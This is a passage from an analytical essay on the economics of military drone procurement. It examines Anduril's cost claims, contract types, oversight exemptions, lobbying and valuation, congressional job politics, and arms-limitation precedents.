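A military service that adopts autonomous systems usually gets a larger budget and keeps most of what it had. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would raise F-35 purchases from 47 to 85 and fund a new crewed fighter, the F-47, alongside drones, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. The planned command for autonomous systems would also create senior posts, and the officers who fill them would have a reason to defend the command's budget.

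Military services tend to resist machines that threaten their own jobs. The Royal Air Force welcomed air control in Iraq, where its aircraft replaced the army's troops. The US Air Force, whose top generals have nearly all been pilots, was stricter than the Army about who could fly its drones and kept a full crew for each Reaper. Safety could also explain the Air Force's choices, since Reapers carry missiles and a crew that watches one aircraft may make fewer mistakes than a crew that watches four.

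Companies can avoid this resistance by offering drones as an addition to existing weapons. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, proposed "supplementing our current force" with cheaper autonomous weapons in his testimony to a House committee (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). He said that the United States still needed its most advanced systems, but that its weapons inventory was "literally missing a zero". If the Pentagon kept every weapon it has and bought nine more for each one at a tenth of the price, it would have ten times as many weapons and would have spent 90 percent more on them.

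### Two ways to pay a contractor

Anduril's argument that it can save money rests on how the government pays for weapons. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers the contractor's allowed expenses and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, they agree on a price in advance, and the company keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Luckey says cost-plus contracts punish efficiency, because a company that cuts the cost of a weapon from $6 million to $3 million loses money.

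He is partly right. American law bars cost-plus contracts in which the fee is a percentage of the final cost. The two sides usually set the fee beforehand, based on an estimate, so an overrun doesn't automatically raise it. But high costs on one order support a high estimate, and a high fee, on the next.

In the table, both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on $8 million in profit. Each contract is in its simplest form, with no bonuses or cost limits. All figures are in millions of dollars.

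| Actual cost | Cost-plus: government pays | Cost-plus: company earns | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 8 | 108 | 58 |
| 100 | 108 | 8 | 108 | 8 |
| 200 | 208 | 8 | 108 | −92 |

A fixed price gives the company a strong reason to cut costs because the company keeps the savings. Taxpayers gain only if the next price is lower, which requires either a competitor who could underbid the company or a government official who knows what the work costs.

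A fixed price also protects the government only as long as the company can absorb a loss. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on a tanker aircraft it agreed to develop under a contract of about $4.9 billion, according to Mathews (2026) in the Fortune article *A turning point at the Pentagon*. Every order under Anduril's Army agreement has a fixed price, and Matthew Steckman, the company's president, told Mathews that the goal was to take risk away from the government. Boeing survived its loss, but a loss of that size would be more than three times Anduril's 2025 revenue, and the Army units that depend on Anduril's products would suffer too.

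Anduril also pays for much of its own development, as most makers of civilian products do. Luckey said it put $900 million into its Fury drone and the factory that builds it. The company still has to recover that money through the drone's price. That would add $9 million to each aircraft if it sells 100, about a third of the $25 million to $30 million that the Air Force expected to pay, or $900,000 if it sells 1,000. Self-funding therefore saves taxpayers the most when a design fails and the investors bear the loss.

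The funding is not entirely private either. ASDNews' *Anduril Expands Rocket Motor Production* (2026), a company announcement, describes a second round of federal money for Anduril's rocket motor plant in Mississippi, after a first in December 2024. Castelion, a missile start-up, is paying for its own factory expansion, but the Pentagon has promised to buy at least 500 of its missiles a year for two years, according to Manufacturing Dive. Luckey accepts that companies can't build aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons on speculation. Those will stay under the older arrangements even if his model works well for drones.

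### A tenth of the price

Luckey told the Hoover Institution that Anduril earns a profit margin of about 40 percent on its most mature products while charging a tenth of what competitors charge. By those figures, if a competitor's weapon sells for $100, Anduril's would sell for $10, cost about $6 to make and earn about $4.

He added that Anduril earns more than its rivals in dollars as well as in percentage terms. For a single weapon, that is true only if the rival earns less than $4 on its $100 sale. A rival with an 8 percent margin earns $8, so Anduril would have to sell more than twice as many weapons to earn more. If the government responded to the low price by buying ten times as many, it would spend the same $100, and Anduril would earn $40. The company profits most when a low price leads to very large orders, which is when taxpayers save the least.

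According to Janes, a defense publisher, Luckey said he founded Anduril to save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars while making tens of billions a year. This is arithmetically possible. If its weapons sold for a tenth of the price of competitors' weapons, $2.2 billion in yearly sales could save about $20 billion. But each weapon sold would have to replace a competitor's weapon one for one, and Brose told Congress that the new weapons would mostly supplement the old ones.

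### Has anyone checked?

Outsiders have little information to test the one-tenth figure. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires companies that win large contracts without enough competition to give the government certified data on their costs. Toh and Ayoub describe how Congress has narrowed the law. The contract threshold has risen from $100,000 in 1962 (about $1.1 million today) to $10 million in 2025. Companies that don't usually work for the military are exempt. So are "commercial items", a category that now includes technology resembling something a civilian might buy. The Pentagon has applied that exemption to Palantir's Maven software and Anduril's underwater drones.

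New companies can fairly object to these rules because certifying costs takes time and accountants, and the paperwork may keep out firms that would push prices down. The Pentagon says competition can keep prices down instead. Anduril beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for its Air Force drone contract, and that contest is better evidence of a good price than any company statement.

But much of the Pentagon's buying has no such contest. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) counted 7,294 companies that got at least 90 percent of their unclassified money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competition. Spending with them rose 57 percent in fiscal 2025, to $97 billion, nearly a quarter of the three services' contract spending.

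The Pentagon also relies more on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many contracting rules. These grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Officials can sign them in months, but Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon buying and later the Air Force, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they risk corruption and contracts too weak to hold companies to their promises. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth, and GAO still found gaps in the data in September 2025.

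The Army's expensive failure with Microsoft's augmented reality headsets shows that technology companies aren't always cheap suppliers. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion. By 2023 the program had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical problem, such as discomfort. Anduril took over the program in 2025.

### Small sales and large expectations

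The new companies are still small compared with the old ones. The figures below come from Toh and Ayoub, except for the last column, which is lobbying divided by contracts.

| Company | Defense contracts, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $150 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $300 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1,900 |
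| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4,900 |

Palantir's lobbying also covers its work for other agencies and its commercial business, so its ratio is somewhat inflated. Even so, both newer companies spend much more on lobbying relative to their sales than the older contractors do. Palantir's lobbying budget has roughly doubled since 2020 and Anduril's has tripled, while Lockheed Martin's and RTX's have fallen slightly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with Pentagon work, together with their employees, donated about 60 percent more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control defense policy.

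Estimates of newer firms' share of contracts depend on which firms analysts count. The hundred leading privately backed companies received 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract money in 2025, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026). A broader count in Inc.'s *The Pentagon Wants Innovation* put defense technology's share at 1 percent, and 88 percent of that went to SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril. The five largest older contractors receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money.

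Investors are betting that this will change. Anduril doubled its revenue to $2.2 billion in 2025 (Washington Technology, *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*, 2026), and its funding round in May 2026 valued it at $61 billion. By October, an offer to buy employees' shares valued it at $90 billion (Dina, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, 2026). That is 41 times its 2025 revenue. If investors someday valued Anduril at twice its yearly sales, a $90 billion valuation would require $45 billion in sales, about a tenth of what the Pentagon spent on weapons and research in 2026.

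Anduril could get there by selling abroad or by taking business from older companies. Taking that business might save taxpayers money. But companies grow more easily when the defense budget is growing. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. In fiscal 2025, federal contract spending on the leading privately backed security companies rose 22 percent, but only to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). The two totals cover different sets of companies, but the gap suggests that many investors will need much larger military orders to get their money back.

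### The older contractors

Lockheed Martin and its peers profit from this trend, so they have little reason to fight it. Lockheed's venture capital arm has stakes in 14 of the hundred leading privately backed firms. Congress created "other transaction" agreements to attract companies that didn't normally work for the military, but most of the money has gone to the big contractors, which often qualify under a loose definition.

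Drones also increase demand for what the older companies already make. Cheap drones may threaten Lockheed's fighters, but they help sell the company's interceptors. Lockheed's new Patriot agreement averages $8.4 billion a year, nearly four times Anduril's total revenue in 2025.

Anduril is moving into traditional defense work. In October 2026 it announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. A company with shipyards, factories and thousands of workers to keep busy will have many of the same interests as the companies it set out to replace.

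### Jobs and votes

Members of Congress care where weapons are built. Older contractors have spread production of major weapons across many congressional districts, which makes those weapons hard to cancel. Congress's defense of the Black Hawk and the F-35 in the 2027 bills fits that pattern, though members also had military reasons to want them. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be doing the same. The company, based in California, has opened factories in Georgia and Mississippi and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island.

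Automation may change who these workers are. Hartley expects advanced weapons to leave the defense industry with fewer employees, fewer plants and higher labor costs per worker, as jobs move from production to science and engineering. Allison Schrager, an economist who writes for Bloomberg, similarly argued in The Star's *A wartime economy set to be different this time* that military spending used to create many middle-class factory jobs, but modern precision weapons tend to be made by more educated workers, so fewer people will share the benefits.

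If they are right, fewer voters will support a drone program than a fighter program of the same size. About 4,400 of Anduril's 7,000 employees work in California, which has only two senators. The new companies can make up for this with campaign money, well-connected investors and former employees in government. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and said he would stay out of most matters affecting the company.

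Brose's testimony suggests the opposite about factory jobs. He argued that today's weapons need scarce, highly specialized labor and that Anduril designs products from commercial parts so that factories can build them quickly in large numbers. A country that bought drones by the hundred thousand might employ many ordinary assembly workers. Congress would then protect drones as it protects fighters, and a future government would find it just as hard to stop buying them.

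### Do interests or threats set the budget?

Economists who study public choice assume that officials pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do in any market. Hartley applies this idea to weapons. Procurement officials and military officers want larger budgets, scientists and engineers enjoy working on the most advanced technology, and companies want profit. Since buyers and sellers both gain from an expensive weapon, neither has much reason to prefer a cheap one. Hartley finds the explanation attractive but cautions that it "needs much more theoretical modelling and empirical testing".

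The opposing view is that governments spend more because they face real dangers, and the end of the Cold War is good evidence for it. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen industry executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to prepare for deep and lasting cuts. Their companies had lobbyists and factories in many congressional districts but couldn't prevent the cuts, and within a couple of decades mergers had reduced dozens of large contractors to five. If industry interests alone set the budget, it should have fallen less. Similarly, Russia's invasion is enough to explain why Ukraine's military spending rose elevenfold between 2021 and 2024.

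Threats do less to explain which weapons governments buy. Senators faced the same threat from China when they rescued more money for F-35s than for drones. Official accounts of the threat may not be independent evidence either. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, drew criticism for investing in AI start-ups while he led a national commission on AI that urged faster military adoption. Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. Schmidt may have been right about the danger, but his investments make it harder to separate the two explanations.

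A useful test would track the savings from programs that came in well under budget during a quiet period. It would support the threat explanation if the money left the defense budget, and Hartley's if the services spent it on something else.

### Rules that would make savings likelier

Cost estimates are the easiest place to start. American law already requires an independent estimate of a major weapon's full life-cycle cost before the Pentagon approves its development or production. But the services kept buying the F-35 even though its upkeep was clearly going to cost more than they could afford. Estimates would matter more if an estimated cost above a set limit automatically reduced the next order. The requirement also covers only large programs, so many small purchases of drones and software can escape it. For those, Congress could require certified cost data whenever a company wins a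 contract without competition, even if the company is new to defense.

Rights to software and technical data let the Pentagon change suppliers. The F-35's new logistics software and the separately bought software for the Air Force's drone wingmen are steps toward that. Companies that paid for their own software will charge a high price for full ownership, and investors value them partly because customers find it hard to leave. The Pentagon may do better to buy only the rights it needs to repair a machine and connect it to other companies' products.

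Personnel cuts are harder to arrange. The closest example is Britain's plan for Iraq, under which Churchill withdrew battalions as he sent in squadrons. Congress could do something similar by authorizing a purchase along with a lower end strength that takes effect once the machine passes its tests. The US Navy did this in the wrong order, cutting its crews before it had machines to do their maintenance work. A service would also resist cuts less if it kept part of the savings. Removing 10,000 posts would save about $1.4 billion a year, so if the service kept half, it would have $700 million a year to spend and the budget would still fall by the same amount.

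None of these rules stops a rival from building more weapons. Governments need agreements to do that, and the best example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years, which ended an expensive race almost at once. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the countries then competed in large cruisers until Britain, Japan and the United States capped their numbers too in 1930. Japan left the system at the end of 1936.

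The simulated nations in Wilmes's model did much the same, competing on numbers in response to a cap on autonomy. An agreement on uncrewed weapons would therefore have to limit how many each side has. Compliance would be easiest to check for large uncrewed warships and aircraft, which satellites can see and inspectors can count, and much harder for small drones that any electronics factory can build.
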